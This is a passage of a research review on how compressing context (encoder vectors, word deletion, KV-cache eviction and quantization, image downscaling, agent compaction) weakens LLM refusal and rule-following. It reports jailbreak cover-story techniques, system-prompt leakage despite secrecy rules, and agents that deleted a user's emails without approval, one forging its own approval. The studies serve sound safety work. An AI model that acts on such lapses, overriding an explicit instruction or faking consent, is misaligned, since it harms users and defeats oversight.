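These three teams tested reconstruction, question answering, summarization, translation and mathematics. None of them seems to have tested refusal.

### Refusal rates in four models

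Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, tested two open models with ICAE and two with ARC-Encoder. They compressed the user's entire request, so the decoder received none of it as text.

They used one language model to write 312 harmless requests and a version of Llama with its refusals removed to write 312 harmful ones. Of the harmful requests, 140 had a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, such as how the police detect fraud. They used half of the requests to develop a repair and the other half, 156 harmless and 156 harmful, to measure refusal. They also tested the models on HarmBench and AdvBench, two existing collections of harmful requests. Another language model, Gemma-3-27b-it, judged whether each response was a refusal.

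The table gives refusal rates for harmful requests, first as text and then as vectors.

| Model and encoder | Nguyen and Lin's test set | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% → 10.9% | 57.5% → 16.5% | 62.7% → 20.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, ARC-Encoder | 96.2% → 36.5% | 84.0% → 47.5% | 93.5% → 70.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC-Encoder | 20.5% → 9.0% | 28.5% → 23.5% | 42.9% → 31.5% |
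| LLaMA-2-7B, ICAE | 97.4% → 85.9% | 99.0% → 77.0% | 99.6% → 91.0% |

Refusal rates fell in all twelve comparisons. Only one of the drops, 5 points for Mistral v0.3 on HarmBench, could easily be due to chance. The models refused at most 3.2% of the harmless requests in either form, with the highest rate for LLaMA-2 with vectors.

Neither the encoder nor the model's refusal rate for text predicts how much refusal drops. On Nguyen and Lin's own test set, ICAE lowered the refusal rate by 52 percentage points in one model and 12 in another. LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3.1 both refused over 96% of the typed requests in that set, but when the requests were compressed, LLaMA-2 still refused most of them and LLaMA-3.1 refused barely a third. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that reliably refuses typed requests will also refuse them as vectors.

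### Why good reconstruction might not preserve refusal

Nguyen and Lin argue that safety training and encoder training reward different things. Safety training teaches the decoder to refuse harmful requests in response to the activations that typed text produces, while reconstruction training rewards the encoder for vectors from which the decoder can recover the text. Many different sets of vectors might allow this equally well, and the reconstruction loss does not favor the ones that also trigger a refusal.

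They describe both encoders as trained "purely" for reconstruction, which is not quite right. Ge and colleagues also trained theirs to continue passages and follow instructions, and Pilchen and colleagues added continuation because reconstruction alone worked badly. In early experiments, Li, McLeish and colleagues likewise found that a model trained only to reconstruct text could do nothing else.

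Training a model to continue web pages or answer questions about documents doesn't reward refusal unless the examples include harmful requests that the model should decline. In ICAE's command-following examples, the vectors always contained the passage and the command stayed as text, so these examples didn't train the encoder to turn the user's own request into vectors.

Latent Context Language Models were trained partly on millions of conversations in which vectors replaced part or all of a message, and all of any message shorter than 32 tokens. If some of those conversations contained refusals, the models could have learned to refuse compressed requests. Measuring their refusal rates would help show whether the problem comes from the vectors themselves or from what the encoder's training leaves out.

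### Does the refusal direction explain the drop?

To look for a cause inside the decoder, Nguyen and Lin trained a linear probe on each layer to predict from typed requests whether the model would refuse. The probe's weights w define a refusal direction, and the score for a request x in layer ℓ is

s(x) = w · h(x),

where h(x) is the activation at the request's final token. A higher score means that the activation lies further in the direction of refusal.

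In the two models that used ICAE, harmful requests that the models refused as text had clearly positive scores in every layer. When the same requests arrived as vectors, the average score was negative, close to that of requests the models answer. This fits the idea that the vectors didn't activate the decoder's refusal direction, so the decoder didn't refuse.

LLaMA-2 doesn't fit this explanation well. Its average score also became negative, yet it still refused 86% of the compressed harmful requests. At least for this model, the score doesn't seem to measure what decides refusal when the input is compressed. Vectors may shift all activations, for harmless and harmful requests alike, which lowers the score without changing the behaviour. The probes were trained only on typed text, so they may not work on vectors.

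Researchers could test this further by comparing the scores of compressed requests that a model refused with the scores of those it answered. They could also add the direction back to the decoder's activations and see whether refusal returns, as Arditi and colleagues did with typed requests.

### Steering the vectors back towards refusal

Nguyen and Lin instead developed Memory Steering, a repair that changes the vectors before the decoder receives them. They designed it for ICAE because the method needs a fixed number of slots.

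They compressed each of their 312 training requests twice, once as written and once with a short note saying that the request violates the AI's safety guidelines. For each slot k, they averaged the vectors over all requests and subtracted:

Δₖ = (average of slot k with the note) − (average of slot k without it).

Adding Δₖ to every request would also make the model refuse harmless ones. They therefore trained a small classifier to estimate, for each slot, the probability pₖ that it contains harmful intent. The steered vector is

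mₖ′ = mₖ + α pₖ Δₖ,

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, a slot that the classifier rates at 0.9 receives 90% of the shift, and one that it rates at 0.02 receives 2%.

The table gives refusal rates for harmful requests at several strengths.

| Input | Mistral v0.2, HarmBench | Mistral v0.2, AdvBench | LLaMA-2, HarmBench | LLaMA-2, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 57.5% | 62.7% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
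| Vectors, no steering | 16.5% | 20.4% | 77.0% | 91.0% |
| Vectors, α = 0.5 | 24.0% | 41.9% | 86.5% | 98.1% |
| Vectors, α = 1 | 39.5% | 67.3% | 94.0% | 99.6% |
| Vectors, α = 2 | 57.5% | 81.2% | 97.5% | 100.0% |

At the highest steering strength, refusal returned to about the level for text or rose above it. The models still refused almost none of the harmless requests when the classifier was used, but they refused many without it, especially LLaMA-2. Answers to harmless requests remained about as good. At that strength, the judge preferred Mistral's steered answer in 31 of 156 cases, the unsteered one in 27, and neither clearly in the rest.

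These results show that the decoder can still refuse when a request arrives as vectors. They also suggest that the vectors retain usable information about harm, since the classifier could pick out harmful requests from the slots alone.

But Nguyen and Lin derived the shift from a note telling the model that a request breaks its rules, so steering may work much like adding that note to every request the classifier flags, rather than restoring what compression removed. Mistral's results suggest this, because with steering it refused 81% of the AdvBench requests, well above its 63% for ordinary text. Adding the note to ordinary text requests would show how much of the gain comes from the note. A developer with a good enough classifier could also block the flagged requests without changing the vectors.

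### Compression, misreading or retraining?

The study's setup differs from how developers usually use these encoders. They mostly compress long documents and leave the user's question as text, so the request arrives in the form that safety training covers. Nguyen and Lin call their setup a stress test. It provides little evidence about whether a typed harmful request is more likely to succeed when a compressed document accompanies it. Adding a blank image can change how readily a model refuses, so adding vectors might too, but nobody seems to have tested this.

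Compressing whole requests is becoming more realistic. Li, McLeish and colleagues tested their model on school mathematics problems with the entire prompt compressed. It solved 89.2% of them at a compression ratio of 4, compared with 93.3% for the original decoder with text. *LatentPress* (2026) describes an encoder for conversation histories as well as long documents, so a user's earlier requests could reach the model as vectors.

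ICAE may not have shortened the requests. Most requests in this kind of test are a sentence or two long. Nguyen and Lin don't report how many slots they used, but with the default of 128, a 20-token request would become more than six times longer. Pilchen and colleagues point out the same problem with a 32-slot version, which lengthened texts of under 30 tokens. If Nguyen and Lin's requests also grew, lack of room can't explain why refusal fell, and the ICAE results show an effect of changing the input's form, not of compressing it.

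Misreading could still account for some of the missing refusals. Nguyen and Lin describe reconstruction as highly accurate, but they didn't measure it on their own requests. If the decoder misunderstood a harmful request and gave an irrelevant answer, the judge would probably have counted this as a failure to refuse. But misreading can't explain every case. In their tests, LLaMA-3.1 declined a typed request about blackmail but answered the compressed version with a list of general strategies, so it had clearly understood. Widespread misreading is also unlikely with ICAE, because Ge and colleagues used it to reconstruct short passages almost perfectly.

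A model that understands a request and doesn't refuse may still give an answer that is vague or useless to a criminal. Nguyen and Lin counted refusals but didn't rate how harmful the answers were. Harm ratings can also vary with the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), human raters found that one kind of attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama-2 and 5.0% against Llama-3. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with one automatic judge, and 3.5% and 7.7% with another, so which model appeared safer depended on the judge. These gaps are much smaller than Mistral v0.2's 52-point drop, but the smaller drops in Nguyen and Lin's results could depend more on the judge.

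Extra training could also explain the ARC-Encoder results. Pilchen and colleagues had released encoders for versions of the models without chat training, so Nguyen and Lin trained them further on a public collection of instructions and dialogues, for 500 steps of 32 examples each. If that collection contained few refusals, the training could have taught the encoder to produce vectors that lead to answers. Such brief training might also have left the encoder less accurate than the original. Neither explanation applies to the ICAE results, which include one of the largest drops, because Nguyen and Lin used encoders that were already available for those models.

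All four decoders are small and date from 2023 and 2024. The results are good evidence that these combinations of model and encoder refuse less, but they don't show how a current model would behave with an encoder whose training included refusals.

### Deleting predictable words

Word deletion keeps the prompt as ordinary text. *LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a small language model to estimate how predictable each token is from the text before it. It deletes the most predictable tokens first, as an earlier tool, Select-Context, also does.

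LLMLingua doesn't compress all parts of a prompt equally. By default, it aims to keep at least 85% of the tokens in the instructions and 90% of those in the question, and it takes most of the savings from the examples in between. If τ is the share of the whole prompt to keep and L its length, the share of the examples to keep is

τ(examples) = [τL − 0.85 L(instructions) − 0.9 L(question)] / L(examples).

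A 1,000-token prompt might contain 100 tokens of instructions, 850 of examples and 50 for the question. To cut it to 200 tokens, the software reserves 85 for the instructions and 45 for the question. That leaves 70 for the examples, about 8% of their original length.

The software first drops whole examples, keeping those the small model predicts least well. It then divides the remaining text into segments of 100 tokens and deletes the most predictable tokens in each. It scores each segment using the shortened versions of earlier segments as context, because the larger model will read those versions. Jiang and colleagues report shortening prompts by a factor of up to 20 with little loss of performance on reasoning, conversation and summarization.

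They define the goal as making the larger model's responses to the short prompt as similar as possible to its responses to the original. In mathematical terms, the aim is to minimize

KL( P(response | short prompt), P(response | original prompt) ),

a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. By this definition, compression has failed if the model answers a short version of a request that it would have refused in full. But LLMLingua doesn't optimize this quantity directly. It deletes tokens according to how predictable they are, which may have little to do with whether they affect refusal.

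A predictable word can still matter a great deal. Suppose every line in a developer's list of rules begins with "Do not". By the fourth line, a small language model will assign "not" a high probability, so the method might delete it and reverse the rule. Keeping 85% of the instructions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Deletion could also weaken a jailbreak by removing the cover story around a harmful request, or strengthen it by removing the words that made the request recognizably harmful. Some jailbreaks contain optimized gibberish strings, which are very hard for a language model to predict, so LLMLingua would tend to keep them and delete ordinary words around them. Losing even a few tokens could still break such a string, because it depends on an exact sequence. These predictions are based on how the method works, and nobody seems to have published refusal rates that test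 them.

Recent large studies of word deletion don't measure refusal. *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (2026) tested 30,000 queries and found that LLMLingua made the whole process up to 18% faster under suitable conditions. *Lost in Compression* (2026) compares ten languages on eleven models, with over 250,000 model calls, to see whether compression widens the gap in cost between English and other languages. *TAAC Cross Provider Safety Analysis of Prompt Compression in LLM Inference*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, also says there is a lack of systematic safety research, though applicants for funding have an interest in finding such a gap.

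Any such test would have to check that the model can still complete ordinary tasks. *AGORA* (2026) examines agents whose prompts were shortened by two types of word-deletion tools. The agents failed almost completely in all 17 settings because deletion damaged the exact format they had to use to write their actions. Such agents would also fail at most harmful tasks, so a test that counted only completed harmful tasks would make word deletion look like an effective safety measure.

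### A compressor trained to expose intent

Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several of LLMLingua's developers, use word deletion as a defence in *SecurityLingua*. They observe that many jailbreaks hide a harmful request in a long cover story. In one example, a user asks the model to play a character in a detective novel and, in the middle of the story, to plan the online sale of illegal goods. Their compressor removes the story and keeps the request for the plan.

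The compressor is a small neural network that estimates the probability that each word belongs to the user's real intent and keeps the words that score above 0.5. The software then inserts these words into the system prompt as a sentence saying what the user wants. It leaves the user's message unchanged, so the model receives both the cover story and a plain statement of the request.

To train the compressor, the researchers built 221,000 pairs of long prompts and short intents by having language models shorten long prompts or expand short ones. Slightly more than half of the pairs were harmless. GPT-4o refused to process 73.7% of the malicious prompts, so the researchers gave those to Mistral-Large, and the few that were left to a version of Llama without safety training.

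They tested the defence on Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with four kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate fell from 35% to 1%, compared with 4% for the best of the other defences. Six of the twelve combinations of model and attack hardly ever worked even without the defence, so the overall average understates its effect on the other six, where the average success rate fell from about 69% to 2.5% (recalculated from the published figures). The strongest attack, which searches at random for text that makes the model comply, succeeded between 78% and 93% of the time without the defence and at most 5% of the time with it.

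SecurityLingua adds about 32 tokens and 25 milliseconds per request. Erase-and-check, the next best defence, adds about 9,000 tokens because it has a model examine many variants of each prompt. With SecurityLingua, GPT-4 refused none of the questions in four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and its average score rose from 69.7 to 72.0. These exam questions don't show how often the defence would make a model refuse innocent requests that sound dangerous.

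This use of compression keeps the original prompt in place, so it saves no tokens, and its success as a safety measure doesn't show that replacing a prompt with a shorter one is safe. The researchers' comparison on one jailbreak suggests caution. They found that LLMLingua-2, a successor to LLMLingua trained for general use, gave too much weight to the cover story, while SecurityLingua picked out the request.

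All three models are now old, and the attacks came from an existing collection. Li, Ahn and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the compressor and tried to mislead it. Such an attacker might hide the harmful words from the compressor, or choose words that would read as an instruction once the software copied them into the system prompt, where they could carry more authority. The fixed opening, which attributes the request to the user, should reduce the second risk.

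Like SecurityLingua, Song and colleagues' remedy for blurred images gives the model the harmful request as plain text, by having the model transcribe the request before judging it. The same approach might work for vectors. A system could compress a long message into vectors and add a short statement, in plain text, of what the user is asking for, which would take a few dozen tokens. Nobody seems to have tried this. For systems that compress only documents, leaving the user's request as text is simpler and avoids depending on a compressor to identify it correctly.

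## What happens when a model's stored context is trimmed or kept at lower precision?

When software trims a model's stored context, the model can stop following one instruction while still following the others. In the main study, the model often broke a rule to keep the system prompt secret while still doing its ordinary task well. Storing the context at lower precision changed few refusals at 8 bits, but the effect at 4 and 3 bits varied greatly between models. Almost no studies have measured how rounding a model's activations or compressing the images it receives affects refusal.

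### How eviction chooses what to drop

The KV cache holds a key and a value for each earlier token in every layer. To write the next token, the model computes a query q, compares it with all the stored keys K, and uses the matches to weight the stored values V:

attention = softmax(qKᵀ/√d) V,

where d is the length of each key. Once software deletes an entry, later tokens can no longer draw on it. Companies accept this loss because the cache is so large. According to *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), it takes up more GPU memory than the model itself when contexts are long and many requests run at once.

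The rule for choosing which entries to delete is called an eviction policy. Many policies score each entry by how much attention it receives and delete the lowest-scoring ones. Suppose a shop's assistant has two rules, and the table shows the share of attention that each word receives from the end of the prompt. (The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token.)

| First rule | Never | share | a | customer's | address |
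|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 4% | 1% | 6% | 12% |
| **Second rule** | **Always** | **answer** | **in** | **formal** | **French** |
| Score | 10% | 14% | 8% | 19% | 24% |

The second rule scores higher mainly because tokens tend to attend to nearby text. If the policy keeps six of the ten entries, it keeps the whole second rule and only "address" from the first. The assistant will still answer in formal French, so a few test questions about opening hours would not reveal the problem.

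Unlike deleting words, real eviction may leave part of the prohibition in place, because the entry for "address" also contains some information about the words before it.

### Leaking the system prompt

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five eviction policies on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (14 billion), deleting up to 90% of the cache entries. The 541 test prompts came from IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as replying in a particular language.

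Some kinds of instruction failed much sooner than others. With a policy called StreamingLLM, Llama 3 almost always replied in the requested language under light compression, but soon stopped doing so as compression increased. Some instructions are harder to preserve even when each is the only one in the prompt. But when prompts contained several instructions, performance deteriorated earlier and in a different pattern, which suggests that the policies also favour some instructions over others.

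The researchers then wrote system prompts with two parts, a secrecy rule telling the model not to reveal its instructions and a task instruction from IFEval. They compressed only the system prompt, then either gave the model a normal request or asked it to repeat its instructions. They measured leakage as

(length of the longest word sequence shared by the instruction and the answer) / (length of the instruction),

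where the shared words must be in the same order but need not be adjacent.

When the secrecy rule came first, the models generally kept doing the task well even at high compression, but they leaked much more of the system prompt. Leakage fell at the highest compression because too little of the prompt was left to repeat. A developer who tested only light and extreme compression could miss the range where leakage is worst.

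The policies differed in which instruction they preserved.

| Policy | Entries it keeps | Instruction it tended to favour |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first four and the most recent | The later one |
| SnapKV | Those that the last few tokens attend to most | The later one |
| H2O | Those that receive the most attention from all later tokens | The later one |
| TOVA | Those that the last token attends to most | The secrecy rule, in either order |
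| K-Norm | Those with the shortest key vectors | The earlier one |

Putting the secrecy rule last protected more of it, but the models then quickly got worse at the task. Keeping equal shares of both instructions isn't enough either. K-Norm came closest to equal shares but performed badly because it often kept the wrong entries within each instruction.

The pattern also appeared in prompts of 1,000 to 2,000 words that asked the model to classify questions. In prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words, the models leaked their instructions even with the full cache, so the test couldn't show whether eviction made leaks more likely.

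### Fair eviction

Chen and colleagues propose a repair called fair eviction, which keeps the same share of every instruction. If instructions X and Y have n(X) and n(Y) entries, the numbers kept, b(X) and b(Y), must satisfy

b(X)/n(X) = b(Y)/n(Y).

The ordinary policy then chooses which entries to keep within each instruction. In the shop example, each rule would keep three words, and the first would keep "share", "customer's" and "address" but still lose "Never". The researchers therefore also tried protecting specific words, namely the part of the secrecy rule that forbids disclosure, and deleting other entries to make room.

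Each repair's score is the average of its gain in task accuracy and its drop in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives averages for deleting 40% to 70% of the cache.

| Policy | Fair eviction, Llama 3 | Fair eviction, Qwen2.5 | Protected words, Llama 3 | Protected words, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.220 | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.169 |
| SnapKV | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.124 |
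| TOVA | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| H2O | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.114 |
| K-Norm | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

If task accuracy stayed the same, a score of 0.22 would mean leakage fell by 0.44. So fair eviction helped StreamingLLM a great deal, but the gains for the other policies were small, and some were within the reported margin of variation. When the average also included lighter compression, fair eviction made K-Norm slightly worse on Qwen2.5. Protecting words worked better than fair eviction for four of the five policies on Qwen2.5, but it requires someone to choose which words to protect.

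Fair eviction also requires the start and end positions of each instruction, and it gives a safety rule no higher priority than a formatting preference. The tests covered only fixed system prompts compressed in advance, not caches trimmed during a conversation.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the leakage test on newer models, but other studies confirm that eviction can remove parts of the prompt that a model needs. In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 models and Phi-4-reasoning, which write long chains of reasoning before answering, and compressed the cache about fourfold on most tasks. With SnapKV, Phi-4-reasoning answered 44.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. When they protected the whole prompt from eviction, it answered 66.7% correctly, close to the 70.7% it achieved without eviction.

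When the prompt was protected, deleting other entries at random worked about as well as the best scoring policies. Wang and colleagues explain that a model repeats the facts it needs as it reasons, but the prompt appears only once. *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026) similarly found that eviction deleted the markers around instructions and questions, and answer quality collapsed.

These studies measured accuracy, not safety. But a safety rule in a system prompt also usually appears only once, so protecting the whole system prompt is a sensible precaution. This uses more memory, and in the tests on programming problems, the longest prompts took up as much as half of the cache.

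A rule may also seem unimportant until someone tries to break it. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with facts about users. In their 100 invented conversations, a user mentions facts such as a drug allergy in passing, and the assistant needs to remember them at the end. Qwen2.5-7B recalled 97% of the facts with its full cache, but at most 1% when the software kept only 20% of the cache, with every policy tested.

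Many earlier tests missed this because they let the policy use the final question when choosing what to keep. SnapKV reached 83% recall with the question available, but a real assistant that trims its cache between turns doesn't have the next question yet. Keeping more of the cache helped, but H2O reached 80% recall only when it kept 60% of the cache, and 96.5% only when it kept 80%.

In 99% of the failures, the model asked the user for the missing information instead of inventing it. Losing a prohibition could be worse, because the model would have no reason to ask whether one existed.

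Newer methods reduce the damage but don't remove this problem. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) estimates how each deletion would change the model's next-token predictions, but it can't guarantee anything about later questions. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) limits how often eviction makes results worse across a population of requests. If the limit were 5% and only 1% of requests were harmful, a system could stay within the limit and still fail on every harmful request.

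### Does eviction weaken refusal?

Eviction made one model refuse jailbreaks less often. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with FastKV, a policy that here passed only 25% of the tokens on to the later layers. Averaged over ten runs, the attack success rate rose from 44.0% to 50.6% for jailbreaks written by Llama itself, and from 29.9% to 63.2% for those written by a Mistral model. Ni and Lao also cite an earlier study in which another policy, SnapKV, barely changed the success of jailbreaks, so the effect may depend on the policy and the attack.

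Their explanation is that a jailbreak's cover story attracts attention, so eviction deletes the words that reveal the harmful request. Their repair, AnchorKV, lowers a token's score if its key resembles those of harmful prompts:

new score = a − λāh,

where a is the token's attention score, ā is the average attention score, h measures how harmful the key looks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 10, the attack success rate fell from 68% to 13%, and the average score on long-document tasks fell by about one point. At λ = 300, the rate rose to 78%.

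This result doesn't fit the explanation well. The penalty makes harmful-looking tokens more likely to be evicted, which should weaken refusal further if the model needs them to recognize harm. Ni and Lao observed that the model sometimes gave stock safety replies unrelated to the question when eviction removed its content. They identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so some of the improvement could come from such replies. They didn't test whether the repair makes the model refuse harmless requests.

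In another example, from *KVzip* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer a question about private information with its full cache but answered it after eviction reduced the cache to 40% of its full size.

### Rounding the cache to fewer bits

Quantization keeps every entry but stores its numbers less precisely. With b bits, software can represent 2ᵇ different levels. If the numbers in a group range from −1 to 2, the gap between levels is

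s = (2 − (−1)) / (2ᵇ − 1).

With 4 bits, the gap s is 3/15 = 0.2, so a stored value of 0.33 becomes 0.4. With 2 bits, s is 1 and the value becomes 0. A single unusually large number can cause a similar error even with 4 bits. If one number in the group is 14, s grows to 15/15 = 1, and 0.33 again becomes 0.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured how storing the KV cache at lower precision affects refusal in eleven open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and counted how many of its original refusals turned into answers. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. At 8 bits, no model lost more than 3.2% of its refusals. The table compares some of the results at lower precision with those at the usual 16 bits.

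| Model and precision | Original refusals lost | Overall refusal rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, 4 bits | 0.2% | 98.8% → 99.0% | 3.7 → 4.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 4 bits | 0.8% | 93.1% → 94.4% | 6.4 → 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2% | 63.1% → 61.9% | 5.2 → 5.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | 99.0% → 10.0% | 6.5 → 44,985 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3 bits | 0.8% | 99.0% → 98.3% | 7.7 → 11.7 |
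| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 20.1% | 91.9% → 74.6% | 5.3 → 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | 51.6% | 93.8% → 47.7% | 6.9 → 62.1 |

Xu and colleagues argue that quantization can "silently" destroy safety while perplexity stays almost normal. For Mistral-7B, their main example, the published rates imply that after quantization, it answered about 50 requests it had refused before and refused about 44 it had answered. Its decisions became less stable, but its overall refusal rate barely changed, so it didn't become much more likely to help with harmful requests overall.

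The results for Yi-1.5-9B are better evidence for the argument. At 3 bits, its refusal rate fell by 17 points while its perplexity rose only moderately. Its refusal rate also fell by about 11 points on HarmBench.

The largest safety losses came from models that quantization had broken more generally. Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity of 44,985 means it could no longer predict ordinary text. At 4 bits, it answered most of AdvBench's harmful requests but refused 97.2% of the harmless requests in another test. At 2 bits, all eleven models lost at least about half of their refusals on AdvBench, and their perplexity rose enormously.

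Quantization can also weaken refusal in software that companies use. In vLLM, a common program for running models, storing Qwen-2.5-7B's cache in 8 bits lowered its refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 99% to 93% in one format and to 69% in another. The second format uses more of its bits to cover a wide range of values and fewer for precision. This was the only model tested in vLLM, and it was unusually sensitive to quantization, so the result doesn't show that 8-bit caches are generally unsafe.

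### Repairing the damage

How software rounds the numbers can matter as much as how many bits it uses. KIVI, an established method, gives each position in the key vectors its own scale, so a large number in one position doesn't make the rounding coarser in the others. It reduced lost refusals from 90.3% to 13.8% in Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, and from 91.8% to 2.9% in Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits.

Xu and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on a few positions in the vectors, and that quantization erases the information in those positions when others contain much larger numbers. The success of separate scales supports this explanation for some models, but the best repair differed for others. Keeping just the first two of Qwen-2.5-7B's 28 layers at 16 bits reduced its lost refusals to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. For Mistral-7B, using separate scales for small groups of positions worked better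 than keeping its most sensitive layers at 16 bits.

### Activations are not weights

Quantizing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, changes the model for every input. Quantizing the KV cache or other activations leaves the weights unchanged and rounds the numbers the model computes from a particular input. Developers therefore can't determine from a study of weight quantization whether a compressed cache is safe.

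Some quantization methods round both a model's weights and its activations. According to *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025), the popular methods AWQ and GPTQ store weights in 4 bits but keep activations at 16 bits, while SmoothQuant reduces both to 8 bits. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested SmoothQuant on harmful requests in English. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers 83.3% of the time before quantization and 82.2% after it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

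With Gemma-7B, however, SmoothQuant made 99.8% of the answers invalid, so the share of unsafe answers fell from 6.9% to zero. Neither result separates the effect of rounding activations from the effect of rounding weights, and no published safety test seems to separate them.

### Compressing and resizing images

Software can also discard information from an image before the vision encoder receives it, by storing fewer brightness levels, using a lossy format such as JPEG, or shrinking the image. With the usual 256 levels, for example, white is 255 and very pale grey text might be 250. If the image is reduced to 16 levels, both become 255 and the text disappears. JPEG discards fine detail, which can blur the edges of small letters.

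No published tests seem to compare refusal on the same images before and after any of these steps. Researchers often treat resizing as routine preparation. For example, Li and colleagues shrank every image longer than 1,024 pixels in their comparison of vision-language models, so their results for larger images describe the reduced versions.

Zhang and colleagues found that small and large images pushed a given model's refusal threshold in the same direction. But they tested this mainly with blank images, which have no detail to lose. The closest evidence for pictures of text comes from Song and colleagues, who found that refusal weakened when they rendered harmful requests at low resolution. Automatic shrinking could plausibly have the same effect on a page that was sharp when the user uploaded it. Resizing can also expose the model to a pattern that was invisible to the user at full size,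 because combining neighbouring pixels can reveal it.

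## Do safety rules survive when an agent summarizes its own history?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to check her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, the agent began deleting emails anyway. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer it was running on.

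Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's explanation. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which usually replaces older history with a summary. Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

This explanation of the cause rests on her account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes the explanation to her. The screenshot she posted shows the agent's commands and her messages, but not the summary. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop.

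Later experiments make her explanation plausible. Summaries often drop rules, and agents that have lost a rule often break it when a later request gives them reason to. It is less clear how much harm this does in ordinary use. The one study of realistic long tasks found that agents broke lost rules slightly more often than kept ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

### How compaction works

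An agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, counts the tokens in the conversation. Compaction usually starts when the count reaches 90% to 95% of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

The harness then prompts a model, normally the one doing the task, to summarize the history. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduce two common prompts for this in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Anthropic's default prompt has the model include anything that would help it continue, such as the current state and next steps, and doesn't mention rules. OpenClaw uses the prompt from the coding agent Pi, which requires fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences.

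The harness then builds a new context, typically keeping the system prompt word for word and replacing the older messages with the summary. Some harnesses also keep the latest messages unchanged, as OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026) describes.

The agent then continues from this new context. Pi includes a message that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), Claude Code's message also includes a warning that the summary may be out of date, the location of the full transcript, and an instruction to carry on "as if the break never happened".

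Compaction shortens text far more than most of the methods in earlier sections. In Wang and colleagues' tests, histories of 100,000 tokens shrank by a factor of 182 on average. Cache eviction also removes earlier tokens, but it uses a fixed scoring rule, whereas in compaction a model selects what to include in a written summary. If the first summary omits a safety rule, the next one usually will too, because the model writes the next summary from the first.

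### Repeating the inbox incident

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and the summary prompt that OpenClaw uses. They gave the agent 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The harness compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens. They ran this 20 times and continued each run from its summary in five ways, with neutral messages such as "Keep going."

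No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations. The instruction survived in only 5 of the 20 summaries, which accounted for 25 of the continuations. Agents deleted emails in 2 of those 25 continuations and in 28 of the 75 without the instruction. These rates are rough because they depend on only 20 summaries.

When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 continuations. One agent wrote what looked like an approval itself, then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The summary's wording may have contributed. In one example, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, so the repeated instruction conflicted with the agent's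 own notes.

### When a later request tests the rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) used shorter, more controlled sessions to test what happens when an agent loses a rule and is then asked to do something the rule forbids. In one session, a company forbids sending email to outsiders. After some harmless work, a user asks the agent to email a contract to an external lawyer. A program checks whether the agent's final tool call breaks the rule, so no one has to judge.

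The benchmark, called ConstraintRot, contains nine such tasks. Five involve a company's own rules, such as a spending limit or a required language. The other four involve norms that models often follow without being told, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Chen ran 1,323 sessions with seven models, 27 for each combination of model and condition. The table shows how often the agents did what the rule prohibited.

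| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
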